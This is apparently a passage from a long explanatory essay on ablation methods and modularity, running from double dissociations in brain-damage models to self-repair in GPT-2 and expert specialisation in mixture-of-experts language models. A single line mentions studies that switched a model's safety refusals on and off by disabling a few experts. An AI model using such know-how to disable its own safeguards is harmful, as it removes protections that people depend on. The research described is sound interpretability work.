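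All the lesions were equally severe, but their effects varied widely. On regular verbs, the scores formed a lopsided bell curve, with most lesions doing moderate harm and a few doing very little or a great deal. Scores on the different kinds of word were only loosely correlated. Some lesions left the network good at regular verbs and bad at irregular nouns, and others did the opposite. Some raised a score above that of the undamaged network. Inferences from crossed scores depend on the assumption that more damage never helps, which this result violates.

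Neurologists who see hundreds of patients usually write up the striking ones. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of cases fall more than two standard deviations below the average. That would be about 24 of 1,065 lesions, easily enough to produce a dissociation in each direction if the two scores vary separately. Two published patients may therefore come from the two extremes of one distribution, and readers cannot tell this from the scores alone.

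Some of the scatter has a simpler source. The corpus contained only 26 irregular nouns, and the undamaged network got 20 of them right. Suppose that a lesion gives each word a 30% chance of failing, independently of the others. The standard deviation of the share that survives is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / *n*)

where *n* is the number of words. For 20 irregular nouns this is about 10 percentage points, and for the 2,254 regular nouns it is about 1. A small category will therefore swing up and down however the network works. Words that resemble one another do not really fail independently, so the true figure for regular nouns will be higher. But scores on 20 words are a weak basis for any claim about how a system handles irregular nouns.

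In one comparison, unlike the rest, very few lesions badly damaged regular verbs while sparing irregular ones, although milder cases did occur. This fits Bullinaria's finding that regular items usually withstand damage better. The full distribution of results reveals this tendency, which two selected cases would hide. Anyone who ablates a random part of an AI module can easily repeat the ablation with different random choices and report the spread.

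### Real differences with the wrong names

Damage sometimes reveals a real division, but not the one the tasks suggest. *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, by McClelland and Lupyan, cites several such networks, including a 1991 model by Farah and McClelland. That model addressed patients who had lost knowledge of living things but not of artefacts, and patients with the opposite loss.

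Farah and McClelland gave their network 60 visual units, for what things look like, and 20 functional units, for what things do. They set the proportions by having people mark the visual and functional descriptions in dictionary definitions. On average, a living thing had 16.1 visual features and 2.1 functional ones, while a non-living thing had 9.4 visual and 6.7 functional. Damage to the visual units mainly impaired knowledge of living things, and damage to the functional units mainly impaired knowledge of artefacts.

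Here, someone who inferred two parts from a double dissociation would be right, because the designers had built two. But if they named the parts "living things" and "artefacts", they would be wrong about both, and the names would lead them to bad predictions. For example, they would expect that damaging the "living things" module would not affect knowledge of what artefacts look like, although that knowledge depends on the same visual units.

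Farah later used this model, among others, to argue against the locality assumption. Damage to its visual units also impaired its knowledge of what living things do, because living things had so few functional features that the network could not retrieve those features without input from the visual units.

Two faults can also produce opposite deficits in a network that isn't divided into parts. McClelland and Lupyan trained a single network to form regular and irregular past tenses after introducing one of two faults. When they removed 80% of the connections, the network got 75% of regular verbs right and 22% of irregular ones. In the other version, they kept all the connections but hid the regular ending from the network in 60% of cases, to imitate children who have trouble hearing the faint final sound in "liked". That network got 38% of regular verbs right and 97% of irregular ones.

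These scores show a crossed double dissociation, even though all verbs share the same units in the network. Irregular verbs depend on particular combinations of sounds, which a sparse network detects poorly. The second fault degrades the network's training data but leaves its connections intact. McClelland and Lupyan admit that the contrast is probably too extreme, because a real hearing problem would also affect some irregular verbs. In trained AI modules, too, gaps in the training data can look like a missing part.

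### Loops and spirals

Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, set out to meet Shallice's challenge with a network in which no unit has much influence and every unit works on both tasks. The tasks are drawing a loop and drawing a spiral. The network calculates a series of numbers, each from the two before it:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = λ*x*ₙ(1 − *x*ₙ₋₁)

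It draws a shape by plotting each number against the one before. The points spiral inwards to a centre if λ, which sets the strength of feedback, is below 2, and settle into a closed loop if λ is above 2. Ganis and Chater replaced each step of the calculation with a group of units whose average activity gives the result, so that losing any one unit makes little difference.

Lesions in the same set of connections can leave the network unable to draw loops or unable to draw spirals. Suppose it draws spirals with λ at 1.95 and loops with λ at 2.05. Damage that removes more excitatory connections than inhibitory ones might multiply the feedback by 0.95. The setting for loops then becomes about 1.95, and the network can only draw spirals. Damage that removes more inhibitory connections might multiply the feedback by 1.05. The setting for spirals then becomes about 2.05, and the network can only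 draw loops.

More feedback helps one task and hurts the other, as a greater readiness to guess would. Larger networks are also vulnerable, because the damage acts through the overall balance of excitation and inhibition. However, the effect requires both tasks to be close to a threshold, and Ganis and Chater accept that one example does not show that a large class of realistic networks would behave this way.

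They also suggest a test that does not involve damage. Their network cannot draw a loop and a spiral at the same time, because it has only one feedback setting. If a person can easily do two dissociated tasks at once, a single system with one shared setting is a less likely explanation for the dissociation.

The loop-and-spiral network is the opposite case to the damaged electrical system in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, which had real modules that double dissociations did not reveal.

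### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

A computer chip is a harder test for the method than a trained network, because engineers know what every part of the chip is for, while a trained network's function is partly unknown even to the people who built it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience techniques to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in several early home computers. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

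The researchers disabled each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game still started. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Losing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Some of these affected only Donkey Kong, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that their function was specific to that game.

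No engineer designed a transistor for a particular game. Each transistor performs a small step in a general operation, such as adding two numbers, and the games differ in which operations they use and when. The use claim is true of these transistors, and so is the selectivity claim for these three games. The content claim is false, and damaging every transistor one at a time was not enough to correct it. The map of lesions also did not show the chip's designed parts, such as the registers that hold numbers and the unit that does arithmetic.

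Part of the problem is the choice of tasks. A video game uses nearly everything a processor can do, so comparing games is a poor way to tell an adder from a register. A researcher who already suspected that the chip had an adder could give it sums to do, compare them with tasks that only move numbers around, and disable whole groups of transistors. That would work much better, but the researcher would need a good hypothesis about the parts before damaging them. Designers of AI systems already have a hypothesis about each module, which is its label, and they can choose tasks to test it. But they may test it only on tasks where a wrong description would predict the results equally well.

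Disabling one transistor at a time can also miss a transistor's role if another one does the same job. The chip could still start a game with any one of the 1,565 apparently idle transistors disabled, but that does not prove that it could do so with all of them disabled.

### Two modules that back each other up

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, examined this limitation in a small network that plays an arcade game. They compared removing its units and connections one at a time with removing many at once. The single removals gave a biased picture of what each element contributed and missed important contributions that the multiple removals revealed.

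The imaginary assistant with a planner and a harm checker shows how this can happen. Suppose the planner leaves out dangerous steps and the checker catches any that get through, so either module alone stops every harmful request. Now suppose a second assistant's checker can recognise dangerous steps only after the planner writes them out, so neither module can stop any harmful request alone. Let *v* be the percentage of harmful requests that an assistant stops with a given set of modules working.

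| Modules working | First assistant (backups) | Second assistant (partners) |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and checker | 100% | 100% |
| Planner only | 100% | 0% |
| Checker only | 100% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% |

In the first assistant, disabling either the checker or the planner alone changes nothing, but disabling both lets every harmful request through. An engineer who ran only the two single tests would conclude that neither module helps to stop harmful requests. In the second assistant, disabling either module removes all the protection, so the same two tests would seem to show that each module provides 100% of it.

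Fakhar and Hilgetag used a method based on the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group among its members. It adds the modules one by one in every possible order, records how much each module raises the score when it joins, and averages the results. With two modules there are two orders, so the planner's share is

½[*v*(planner) − *v*(neither)] + ½[*v*(both) − *v*(checker)]

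In the first assistant this is ½(100 − 0) + ½(100 − 100) = 50. The checker also gets 50, so the two shares add up to the full 100. This corrects the impression that neither module matters.

But the second assistant gives the same result, since ½(0 − 0) + ½(100 − 0) is also 50. Shapley values divide the credit without showing whether two modules are backups or partners. An engineer needs to know which, because the first assistant survives the failure of one module and the second does not. The difference appears in the combined effect,

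*v*(both) − *v*(planner) − *v*(checker) + *v*(neither)

which is −100 for the backups and +100 for the partners.

The number of tests these calculations require grows quickly, because *n* modules can be on or off in 2ⁿ combinations. Three modules need eight tests, but thirty would need more than a billion, so researchers usually test a random sample of orders. When a system has only a handful of named modules, however, researchers can often test every combination and have little excuse for stopping at single ablations. The results still measure only use and selectivity, not content.

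### Language models that compensate for damage

Language models also develop backups that nobody designed. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer, "Mary", to a few attention heads, which are small parts of a transformer that copy information from one word's position to another's. They called the heads that copied the right name "name movers".

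When the researchers disabled all the name movers, the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before copied the name instead. Someone who began by ablating the name movers and checking the output would have had good reason to dismiss them, even though they did most of the copying in the undamaged model. The claim that only the name movers copy the name would also have been false, although the backup heads did so mainly when the name movers were disabled.

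McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a language model with 7 billion weights. When they disabled whole attention layers, later layers changed their output in ways that partly made up for the loss. The developers had trained this model without dropout, a technique that disables random units during training so that a network learns not to rely on any of them. A network can therefore compensate for missing parts even if it was not trained with parts disabled.

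Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled individual heads in several model families, using ordinary text instead of specially built sentences. They found self-repair throughout, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between texts. Sometimes the later parts overcorrected, leaving the model with a stronger preference for the word than before the damage.

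Some of the apparent repair involves no backup. Before choosing a word, these models rescale their final activity to a standard size. Removing a head can make the total smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains, including the support for the right word. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this can make up for as much as 30% of a head's direct effect. Apparent repair also occurs because some neurons routinely cancel part of what an earlier head has written. Suppose a head adds 10 points in favour of a word and later neurons subtract 4, for a net gain of 6. If the head is disabled, the neurons have nothing to cancel, and the score falls by 6 instead of 10. No other part has taken over the head's job, even though the later neurons seem to have repaired 4 points of damage.

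Researchers can separate these possibilities by disabling a head twice. The first time, they hold every later part at the values it had in the undamaged model, which measures the head's direct effect on the output. The second time, they let the later parts respond. If the score falls by 10 in the first test and by 6 in the second, the later parts have offset 4 points. Researchers still have to check which parts changed and what each added to find out whether a backup was responsible.

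## Do the experts in mixture-of-experts language models specialise by subject?

A large mixture-of-experts language model contains thousands of modules that designers call experts. People often take the name to mean that each module specialises in a subject, such as mathematics or law. Some studies support that reading and others reject it. They disagree partly because some only recorded which experts each text used, while others disabled experts and measured what the model then did worse.

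### The router and the experts

Inside a language model, each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that every layer updates. In an ordinary transformer, part of each layer is a feed-forward network, which processes one token's hidden state *x* at a time. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces this network with many separate ones, *E*₁ to *E*ₙ, and adds a router. The router computes a score for every expert, converts the scores into positive weights *g*ᵢ(*x*) that add up to 1, and keeps only the *k* experts with the largest weights. The output is the weighted sum over those *k* experts:

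*y* = Σ *g*ᵢ(*x*) · *E*ᵢ(*x*)

Suppose a layer has four experts with weights 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, and keeps the two with the largest weights. The output is 0.5 *E*₁(*x*) + 0.3 *E*₃(*x*). Some models also rescale the two remaining weights to add up to 1, which makes them 0.625 and 0.375.

Engineers use this design because it lets a model have many more weights without much more computation per token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has 48 layers with 128 experts each and uses eight experts per layer for each token. It therefore has 6,144 experts, and each token uses 384 of them. Expert 50 in one layer has no built-in connection to expert 50 in the next.

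Developers train the router and the experts together to predict the next token, and usually add a correction that spreads tokens more evenly across the experts. They do not ordinarily assign experts to subjects. The architecture guarantees only that an expert processes no tokens except those the router sends it. Calling one "the maths expert" is therefore a claim about what training happened to produce.

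### Which experts each subject uses

If experts specialised by subject, texts on different subjects should go to different experts. In *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues tested this in three models using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects. They sorted the subjects into nine groups, such as physics, humanities, and business and law, and averaged the router's weights within each group. They then looked for experts that ranked among the top *k* in more than 80% of the groups, and called the highest and most consistently ranked of these the layer's "standing committee".

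Every layer had a committee of one to five experts. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts available to the router received 70.5% of the routing weight. The subject groups also had similar lists of top experts. When two groups' lists were compared, on average about 87% of the experts on either list were on both.

These figures may overstate the sharing, because by default the researchers recorded the routing only at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice prompts tend to end the same way whatever the subject. They also tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages. The committees were still small, but their share of the routing weight ranged from 12% to 66% across the reported layers.

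A shared core is also compatible with subject specialists outside it. Committee members tended to receive words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" in every subject, while chemical symbols and financial jargon went to many different experts depending on the context. Text on every subject uses grammar, so a few experts that handle it would be used heavily throughout even if all the others specialised by subject.

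In some models, experts specialise more clearly by language than by subject. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compares the average weight that each expert receives on Hebrew and on English. In a Nemotron model, 18 of 128 experts received clearly more weight on Hebrew, 16 received clearly more on English, and 94 showed no clear difference. In a Qwen model, more than half of the experts received clearly more weight on one of the two languages.

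### Similar hidden states go to similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain such differences by the form of the router. It computes its scores by multiplying the hidden state by a fixed table of weights, *P*. For two tokens with hidden states *h*₁ and *h*₂, the scores therefore satisfy

‖*Ph*₁ − *Ph*₂‖ ≤ ‖*P*‖ · ‖*h*₁ − *h*₂‖

Here ‖*P*‖ is the largest factor by which the table can stretch the difference between two hidden states. If two hidden states are close, their scores must be close too, so the two tokens will tend to go to the same experts. (The paper proves a tighter version of this bound that accounts for the directions in which real hidden states vary.) But tokens that share experts need not have similar hidden states, because the table can give very different hidden states the same scores.

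On this account, maths and everyday web text use different experts because the model already represents them differently before they reach the router. This explains how routing could follow subjects, but it also means that a label based on routing describes the model's hidden states at least as much as it describes the expert.

The paper also shows how poorly routing can match what a person would expect. The researchers took solutions to 30 competition maths questions, written by many reasoning models, and recorded which experts three mixture-of-experts models used to process them. Solutions to the same question by two different reasoning models shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, about the same as one reasoning model's solutions to different questions. Routing therefore depended about as much on which model wrote a solution as on which problem it solved. However, all the questions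 were maths, so this is evidence about individual problems, not whole subjects.

Routing also changed between reading and writing. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the model used nearly identical experts to read a hard exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon, but the routing diverged as it wrote its answer to the question. When the researchers kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, the model predicted the text of prompts almost as well as before but did substantially worse on generated answers. A study that records routing only while a model reads questions, as *The Illusion of Specialization* did, can therefore miss experts that matter when it writes answers.

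### Spices and preprocessor directives

*RouterInterp* observes that text contains far more kinds of material than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several kinds. These might all belong to one subject, as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures do, or they might be unrelated.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activity as a few active features out of many thousands, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable thing. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would choose it. A language model described each feature in words, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had a single narrow topic, all 20 of its features would fall into one cluster, whereas 20 random features would fall into about 16.6. The experts' features fell into an average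 of 10.8 clusters in the last layer of OLMoE, a small open model, and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b. One expert responded both to C/C++ preprocessor directives (instructions to a compiler) and to spices and herbs.

Training might produce such combinations for two reasons. First, spices and compiler instructions rarely appear together, so one expert can handle both without the two jobs interfering. Second, if a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, spreading its tokens evenly over all the experts splits each subject among many of them.

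The cluster count makes experts look somewhat less coherent than they are, because 50 clusters can split a single subject. An expert devoted entirely to programming could have features in separate clusters for web pages, databases and compiler instructions. But the expert that combines preprocessor and spice features would be a mixture under any sensible division into subjects.

*RouterInterp* also responds to studies that seem to show subject specialisation. Researchers have removed half of a model's experts and kept most of its coding ability, found experts that prefer particular languages, and switched a model's safety refusals on and off by disabling a few experts. Those results show that certain experts take part in a task, but not that they are limited to it.

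### Busy experts and important experts

All this evidence concerns which experts receive which tokens. Engineers who want a smaller model often assume that the experts with the lowest routing statistics matter least and can be removed. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether such statistics predict the effect of disabling an expert.

The study tested whether four statistics, including how often the router picks an expert and how much weight the expert receives when picked, track an expert's importance. At each of 200 positions in a text, the researchers separately disabled the active experts with the highest and lowest values of a statistic, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. If the statistic tracked importance, disabling the highest-ranked expert should usually have done more harm. They tested the four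 statistics at five layers in each of three models, and none of the 60 tests showed a reliable difference of this kind.

As a comparison, Engmann and colleagues ranked the experts by the weight the router gave them for that token. This ranking predicted importance in one place, the last layer of OLMoE, with an effect size of 0.23 (the average difference divided by its standard deviation). They take this as a sign that their method could have detected a real effect, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The largest effect among the 60 tests was 0.22, in the last layer of a Qwen model, and they dismissed it because a second statistical test did not confirm it at their strict threshold. The OLMoE result also failed to meet that threshold on the second test. With 200 positions per test, the method could have missed weak relationships in many places.

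A further experiment may explain the failure. Engmann and colleagues disabled up to seven of the eight active experts in one layer of OLMoE at a time, starting with those that had the most weight. They measured the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. They tested six layers, and in all but the last, disabling seven experts raised the average loss by at most 0.083, which is a drop of about 8% in the typical probability of the correct token. In the last layer the loss rose by 0.431, a drop of about 35%, but even there most predictions hardly changed and a minority became much worse.

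If a layer can lose seven of its eight active experts with little effect, it is hard to tell what any one of them contributes. The rest of the model may be carrying the token's representation forward or compensating for the loss, as in studies of self-repair. An expert could receive every legal text in a corpus even if the model's answers to legal questions don't depend on it.

Standing committees may be an exception. *The Illusion of Specialization* reports the effect of disabling the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with main results for three layers. Depending on the layer, the share of correct MMLU answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to over a third. The paper acknowledges that it did not compare this with disabling random experts, or equally busy experts outside the committee. Without that comparison, the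 result supports only the claim that the model uses the committee. The result may also be specific to this model. In Command A+, a much larger model, disabling as many as 32 of the most widely shared experts lowered accuracy on a harder version of MMLU by only about 11 percentage points.

### Six expert families in Command A+

*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) directly tests the selectivity claim on Command A+, an open model from Cohere with 218 billion weights. Each layer has 128 experts, eight of which are active for each token, plus one that is always on.

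Salomone and colleagues first recorded the model's routing on Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general questions. For each category, they selected the 16 experts most associated with it and called them a family. They fixed the six families, and what each should be for, before disabling anything, so that they could not choose names to match the damage.

They disabled one family at a time by stopping the router from choosing its members, so other experts took their place. A family counted as a module for its named job if it passed two tests.

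The first was a comparison with random experts. Disabling any 16 of the 128 experts does some harm, so a rise in the loss on Arabic text could simply reflect a damaged model. Salomone and colleagues disabled about ten random sets of 16 and measured the harm. Disabling a family had to harm performance on its own job by more than the average for the random sets plus two standard deviations.

Under the second test, their selectivity rule, the harm to the worst-affected other job could be at most one third of the harm to the family's own job. They compared languages only with other languages, and skills only with other skills.

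The table shows how much the average loss per token rose, using Wikipedia text for the languages.

| Family | Harm to its own job | Bar set by random experts | Worst harm to another job | Limit (one third of own harm) | Passes both tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.60 | Yes |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.43 | Yes, by 0.002 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.21 | No |
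| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.12 | Yes |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.16 | No, by 0.009 |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | – | No |

Disabling the Arabic family of experts raised the loss on Arabic by 1.80, nearly three times the bar for random experts. This made the correct next token about a sixth as likely on average, since *e*^1.80 is about 6. Among the other languages, the loss rose most on English, by 0.43, which is 24% of the rise on Arabic.

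Disabling the Spanish family raised the loss on Arabic by the same 0.43 and the loss on Spanish by 1.29. A third of 1.29 is 0.43, so Spanish passed the one-third threshold by a margin too small to show at two decimal places. Code failed by a margin almost as small. Three of the six families passed, but a slightly different threshold would have changed the count.

Salomone and colleagues therefore added a stricter rule that allows for sampling error. It compares the lowest plausible value for the harm to the family's own job with the highest plausible value for the harm to others. Spanish failed. Its lowest plausible value was 1.23, which set the limit for harm to others at a third of that, or 0.41, and the harm to Arabic exceeded this even before any allowance for error. Mathematics also failed, and only Arabic passed.

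Whether a family seemed selective also depended on the test text and on how the researchers measured harm. Disabling the Spanish family damaged Arabic on Wikipedia text but not on another set of passages, where the family was clearly selective. The mathematics family seemed selective when the researchers measured the probability the model gave to correct solutions, but not when they asked it to solve problems. Disabling that family lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on maths problems and by 11 on general questions, perhaps because both require the same reasoning. With the code family disabled, the model solved as many programming problems as before but became much worse at predicting the text of the problems.

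By reporting only one measure, someone could use these data to support either the claim that Command A+ has a mathematics module or the claim that it doesn't. Numerical precision also affected the results. The main tests used a compressed version of the model, which stores its weights with fewer digits. On the full-precision version, the Arabic result was almost identical (1.81), but Spanish now narrowly failed even the lenient rule.

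The accuracy tests used only 25 maths problems, 80 general questions and 60 programming problems. A drop of 16 points in maths is therefore four problems, and 60 programming problems are too few to show that the code family is unnecessary for writing programs. Salomone and colleagues draw conclusions about only one main model. They checked their method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where earlier work had reported separate experts for languages and tasks, and found the same separation. But the check they report concerns overlap in routing, so it gives less assurance about the ablations. They also had no negative control, a system known to lack such families, to show how often the method finds modules that are not there.

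The method for choosing families may also have hidden some specialisation. As described, a family is a set of 16 expert numbers, and the experts with those numbers were disabled in every layer. Since expert 30 in one layer is unrelated to expert 30 in another, such a family probably mixes relevant experts with irrelevant ones. Choosing a separate set for each layer might give clearer results.

Even the Arabic result doesn't settle the content claim. Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic stands out because of its distinct script and vocabulary. The family might process Arabic letters, Arabic grammar or both. Testing it on Persian, an unrelated language that uses the same script, would help to tell these apart.

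### Experts with small jobs

Other researchers have found experts that seem to have specific functions, usually much narrower than a school subject. For *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), Herbst, Wermter and Lee collected the 20 passages on which each expert had its largest effect on the hidden state. They gave a language model these passages and the words that the expert made more likely, and asked it to describe the expert's function in one sentence.

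Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts do narrow tasks, rather than specialising in broad domains or simply processing particular tokens. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a code for typesetting mathematics, and another helps to complete chemical names such as "glutamine". An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

To check the descriptions, they wrote new sentences for 30 of the OLMoE experts. For example, one expert should become active at the second "the" in "We need to address the elephant in the room" and make "room" more likely. In most cases, the intended expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the predicted word. When they used sentences written for other experts, the router did not choose the expert at all in 80% of cases.

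Herbst and colleagues call this causal evidence, but they calculated how far each expert's output pushed the model towards the word and did not disable any experts. An expert's output can push the model strongly towards "room" even if the model would have produced "room" without it. Herbst and colleagues recommend treating the labels as tentative and testing them further, including by ablation.

In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) disabled experts in a small model with 1,024 tiny experts in each of its eight layers. Each expert detects one direction in the hidden state and adds a multiple of a second, fixed direction to it. The researchers could therefore work out from the weights alone which words an expert makes more likely. About 15% of the experts had a clear theme, such as "before, after, prior, earlier" or European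 capitals, and most of the rest were mixtures.

Disabling one of the experts for words about time made such words 34% less likely in sentences that called for them. Disabling a geographic expert made place names 23% less likely. Disabling two other experts, one for numbers and one for words like "moreover", had almost no effect, apparently because the router rarely chose them for the test sentences. Disabling random experts also had no effect, but this was a weak comparison, since a random expert out of 1,024 is unlikely to be active. Replacing the geographic expert's output direction gave a stronger result, nearly halving the probability of place names where they belonged and changing nothing in unrelated sentences. For a few tiny experts, there is good evidence that the model uses them and some evidence that their effects are selective, and the weights show what each expert writes.

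The most detailed case for specialisation in a larger model came in November, in *SAE Interprets MoE*. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the output of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. That output is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, so they could calculate how much each expert contributed to every feature. In one layer, the router gave its top expert 23% of the weight on average, but the largest contributor to a feature supplied 51% of the experts' contributions to it. Most features depended mainly on one or two experts.

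A language model then described the features that each expert dominated. For expert 50 in that layer, 86.7% of the features concerned Java programming, against 1.9% of features drawn at random from the other experts. Expert 57 covered web pages (78.6% against 3.5%) and expert 1 covered geometry (78.1% against 2.0%). The layer had 28 experts for computing and 20 for mathematics and reasoning, mostly with different specialities. Another 21 dealt with the form of text, such as punctuation and document structure, which a study that sorts text by subject would miss.

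Not every expert specialised in one subject. Expert 72, for example, covered both coding algorithms and physical fitness. Zhuo and colleagues studied only one model and did not disable any experts, so their evidence concerns what experts contribute but does not establish what the model needs from them.

### How large a job the label names

Herbst and colleagues tested their descriptions by having a language model use each one to tell passages where the expert was active from passages where it wasn't. Most descriptions got an F1 above 0.8. When *RouterInterp* applied the same description method to OLMoE, the average was 0.305.

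The two tests measured different things. Herbst and colleagues used passages on which the expert acted most strongly, and half of the examples were positive. A scorer that always answered "active" would get 0.67. *RouterInterp* used ordinary passages, of which only 15% were positive, so the same scorer would get 0.26. It also required a closer match between the passage and the description. A description such as "closes LaTeX brackets" can therefore fit the passages on which an expert acts most strongly but fail to fit most of the others on which it is active. *RouterInterp*'s own descriptions, which list several functions for each expert, scored 0.60 on OLMoE.

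Both sides can accept that experts have narrow jobs, but they disagree about whether one expert's jobs are related. In Qwen3-30B-A3B they often seem to be, as with Java, while *RouterInterp* found unrelated mixtures in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b. Differences between the models may explain part of this. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses one sixteenth of its experts for each token, while the other two use one eighth, and Herbst and colleagues found that experts were easier to describe in models that use a smaller fraction. The methods also differ. *RouterInterp* examined what leads the router to choose an expert, while Zhuo and colleagues examined what the expert adds to the output. Applying both methods to the same layer would show how much of the disagreement comes from the methods.

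Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* that the expert is the wrong unit to examine when looking for specialisation by subject. For each of several kinds of text, such as medicine, code and mathematics, they ranked the neurons inside the experts of six models by how much each contributed, and selected the top 6.25%. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%.

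The neurons listed for only one subject were spread unevenly across many experts. Between 13% and 23% of the experts held an unusually large share of a subject's neurons, together accounting for 66% to 83% of them. The router also sent more of that subject's text to those experts. An expert can therefore favour medicine and still process text on several other subjects, which would explain why some routing studies find subject preferences and others find no clear boundaries.

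They also found that when they removed half of the neurons inside the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model's score on a programming test depended on which half they kept. The model scored 4.0 when they chose the neurons using eleven kinds of text, and 66.8 when they used only five kinds, all of which involved generating text.

Nearly all of this evidence counts against saying that an expert "does mathematics", because many experts contribute to mathematics and most of them probably do other things too. The claim that an expert contributes mainly to features for Java is better supported, at least for one expert in one model. Zhuo and colleagues point out that, if this claim is right, removing the expert should mainly affect the features it dominates, but they did not test this. A convincing test would disable expert 50, compare the harm to Java with the harm to other programming languages,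 and repeat the comparison with other experts that are equally active on Java code.

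## Can separate functions exist where no separate modules were designed?

An ordinary transformer sends every token through the same layers, and its designers do not assign any part of a layer to grammar, arithmetic or anything else. Training may still produce parts with separate functions. If it does, someone who looks for a function only in a module named for it may not find it. But without designed boundaries, researchers have to search for the parts, and if they try enough ways of dividing the network, one may look modular by chance.

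### Masks and clusters

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained a network and then searched it for parts. They froze its weights and trained a mask that keeps or removes each weight, with a penalty that favours removal. A mask trained only on addition problems keeps roughly the weights that the network needs for addition.

Csordás and colleagues trained one network to add and multiply two-digit numbers, using the same input and output units for both. The masks for the two operations shared fewer weights in the middle layers than in the input and output layers, so training had produced some specialisation. Another network had to add two separate pairs of numbers, each with its own inputs and outputs. It learned addition separately for each pair instead of learning it once and using it for both. When the researchers removed the weights that the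 network needed for the first sum, its accuracy on that sum fell to 2%, while its accuracy on the second stayed at 100%.

Csordás and colleagues concluded that whether a network shares weights between operations depends more on where information enters and leaves the network than on how similar the operations are. Someone who found the weights for the first sum could correctly say that they add, but would be wrong to say that only those weights add, because a second set elsewhere in the network does too.

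In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) clustered the neurons of image classifiers by connection strength or by how closely their activity correlated, without choosing a function first. They then disabled each cluster, one layer at a time, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from disabling 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer.

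An unusually large number of clusters ranked among the most important groups. But the typical cluster was not always more important than a random group, and in ResNet18, a widely used classifier, it was slightly less important. The neurons in a cluster tended to respond strongly to the same image, but disabling a cluster rarely affected particular classes, such as cats or trucks, more than others. A group of neurons can therefore work together and matter a good deal without having a function that matches a category people had already named. Hod and colleagues recommend using their method to decide which groups deserve closer study.

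### Four kinds of task in six language models

In August 2026, Han, Andreas and colleagues published a much larger test, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six language models on 46 tasks from four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. The models have 24 to 123 billion weights, and none has separate experts.

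Every problem came in two versions with different right answers. For example, "The keys on the table" calls for "are", and "The key on the table" calls for "is". The researchers used attribution patching, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to the difference:

score = (*z*₁ − *z*₂) × *g*

Here *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the neuron's activity on the original and alternative versions, and *g* is how much a small increase in that activity raises the model's preference for the original answer. Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and each extra unit of activity adds 0.2 to the preference for "are". Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron that responds to plurals but doesn't influence the verb scores zero. The score is an estimate because it assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change in activity, but it can be calculated for all the neurons at once,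 without a separate test for each.

For each task, Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the problems and selected the top 0.1% of neurons, about 1,300 to 2,500 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

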